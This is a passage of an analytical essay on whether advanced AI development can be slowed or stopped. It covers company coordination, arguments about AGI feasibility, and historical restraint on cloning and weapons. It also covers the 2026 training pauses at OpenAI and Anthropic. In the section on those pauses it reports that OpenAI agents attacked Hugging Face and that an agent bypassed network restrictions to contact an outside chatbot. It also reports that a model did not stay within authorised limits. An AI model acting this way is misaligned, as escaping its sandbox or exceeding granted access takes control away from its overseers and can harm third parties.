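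So it matters whether an AI company is more like the scientist or the bandits. It is like the scientist if its chips, staff and customers would all go to rivals when it stopped, since stopping would then change little. If some of the money and effort would leave the industry instead, the company is like one of the bandits, because its work speeds up AI development. *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down*, a LessWrong post, argued that nobody would necessarily replace the three leading companies, because no other organisation had a serious plan for building AGI. This is less plausible now that Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies also build very capable models.

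Joint restraint could still achieve far more than one company's restraint. Suppose there are five leading companies. If all five stop, advanced AI arrives 24 months later, but if one stops alone, it arrives only one month later. If there is a 10% chance that the first company's example persuades the other four, the expected delay from stopping is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 24 = 3.3 months.

Kagan's own solution to the problem is that people who cannot tell whether their act will make a difference should count the chance that it will. But a company should also count the chance that stopping gives the lead to someone less careful, and that risk might outweigh the three months.

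Once the companies have agreed to stop, one that secretly continues cannot use the scientist's excuse, because the others have stopped. It would also be treating them unfairly. Glover gives fairness little weight unless one person's failure to help makes things harder for the rest, as when someone stops pushing a stalled car. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on his essay, objects that unfairness may be bad even if it burdens nobody. In this case the unfairness would burden the other companies, because they would lose customers to the one that cheated.

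### Can people build it?

The strongest recent argument against the first claim is mathematical. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but deny that engineers can recreate it by training a system on examples of human behaviour. They imagine an engineer with every advantage, including perfect data and any learning method she likes, who has to find a program that responds to situations as a person might, with only slightly better than chance accuracy. They prove that a method that could always do this in a reasonable time could also solve problems that most computer scientists believe can't be solved efficiently. They conclude that AGI is not inevitable and that systems built in the near future will be "decoys".

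In a reply published the same year, Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. It is much harder to find a method that has to work for every possible pattern of situations and responses than one that has to work only for the patterns people actually produce, which are highly structured. Repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of which patterns real learning systems can learn easily.

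This reply seems right. Researchers proved decades ago that training even a three-unit neural network is, in the worst case, the same kind of hard problem, yet engineers now train networks with billions of connections. The reply shows only that this proof does not rule out AGI, not that AGI is feasible. Even a sound proof about learning from human behaviour would not rule out other ways of building AGI.

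The companies' own expectations are not certainties either. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects present methods to keep delivering progress, but calls this an assumption and considers how it might fail. If progress slowed drastically, its safety measures would be much less necessary. If a different method overtook the present one, many of the company's plans would no longer be suitable. Either outcome could make a confident prediction of when AGI will arrive wrong, without proving AGI impossible.

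### Technologies that people held back

People have slowed or abandoned many technologies that they knew how to develop. In a 2022 essay, "Let's think about slowing down AI", Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave examples including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Such restraint can do a lot of harm. For decades, American regulators kept researchers from testing group A streptococcus vaccines on people, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year.

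Human cloning is probably the best example against the second claim. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but no one is known to have cloned a person, even though no worldwide treaty forbids it. Many countries banned it separately, and few people wanted it. In "Paths Untaken" (2022), Matthijs Maas warns that people may underestimate how common restraint is, because technologies that nobody developed attract less attention than those that changed the world.

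The record on weapons is more mixed. The German chemist Fritz Haber, who had helped introduce poison gas in the First World War, said on receiving his Nobel Prize that "In no future war will the military be able to ignore poison gas", as quoted in an article from NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the American National Defense University. In 1925, governments agreed in Geneva not to use gas in war. According to *Warfare*, an encyclopedia article, the agreement did not forbid making or storing it, many countries reserved the right to retaliate, and Italy and Japan used gas in the following years. But the armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War hardly used it in battle. Haber was right that they could not ignore gas, since they kept large stocks and issued masks, but anyone who took him to mean that its use was inevitable was largely wrong.

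The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, public concern and hearings in Congress led to a policy review, which led to the decision. A treaty banning the weapons followed in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. The American decision therefore helped to produce an agreement but did not stop the country's main rival from developing the weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because governments took such warnings seriously. Treaties have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, though they did not prevent their invention.

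AI differs from these cases in ways that mostly make restraint harder. Biological weapons had no commercial market, and American officials doubted their military value, but AI already earns companies billions and might help to cure diseases. Anyone can copy software, and inspectors looking at a data centre can't easily tell a forbidden training run from permitted work. But training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres large enough to hold them are hard to hide. In that respect, a limit on AI might be easier to enforce than a ban on growing bacteria, which takes only an ordinary laboratory.

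### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic applied the scientist's reasoning to company policy when it gave up its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, as it reported in "Path to Astra" (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in "Improving our alignment and security efforts", that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

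In a policy essay earlier in the year, Amodei had called measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips "not enough". On 12 September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match the commitment. This is some evidence that a leading company can get its rivals to copy a precaution, although letting in evaluators is a much smaller concession than stopping. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

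Later that month, an OpenAI agent bypassed network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and any use that involved tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

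These events show that a company can resist commercial pressure and quickly stop very expensive work it considers dangerous. They are not evidence that it would stop for years, or that AI as a whole slowed down. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold on its largest run ended, and said the later pause would end once it had better safeguards. A two-week pause may also delay progress by less than two weeks, because researchers can work on something else in the meantime.

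The other companies didn't stop either. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September, days after OpenAI's broader pause. But both models had presumably been in development for months, so their timing doesn't show that either company sped up to take advantage of the pause. It would be more informative to know whether rivals began larger training runs or hired OpenAI's researchers during the pause.

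The American government has refused to slow AI down. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and then, according to the Associated Press, vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China had also just agreed to hold talks on AI. Trump's refusal makes a coordinated slowdown less likely for now, but it is poor evidence for the third claim, because he or a later president could choose differently.

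### What would count against each claim

If developers kept adding computing power and better methods for many years but their systems stopped improving, that would count against the claim that people can build advanced AI. One disappointing year or one failed method would not. A proof like van Rooij's would count against the claim if it covered the kinds of data and learning systems that people actually use.

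The second claim is a prediction that without coordination, someone will build advanced AI. It would be refuted if people knew how to build advanced AI, had no agreement against doing so, and still held back for a long time, as they have with human cloning. It would also be weaker if the leading companies stopped and nobody replaced them. So far, several companies have joined the competition, which supports the prediction.

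The third claim is the hardest to test, because its supporters can call any pause, however long, a delay. They should therefore say how long a pause would have to last to change their minds. For example, if the United States, China and the main chipmakers enforced a limit for twenty years while people knew how to go further, the claim would be much harder to defend. It would be stronger if training became very cheap. Suppose a system costs $10 billion to train today and the cost falls by two thirds each year. After seven years it would cost less than $5 million, and thousands of organisations could afford it. A limit that had to bind only a few giant companies in 2026 would then have to bind all of those organisations. But a limit on large training runs would probably also slow the research that makes training cheaper, so the cost might not keep falling that fast.

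The fourth claim is wrong if the date passes without advanced AI. The forecaster should define advanced AI and say which policies she is assuming. If she predicted AGI by 2032 assuming that no government would limit training, and governments then limited it in 2029, a missed date would not show that she had misjudged the technology.
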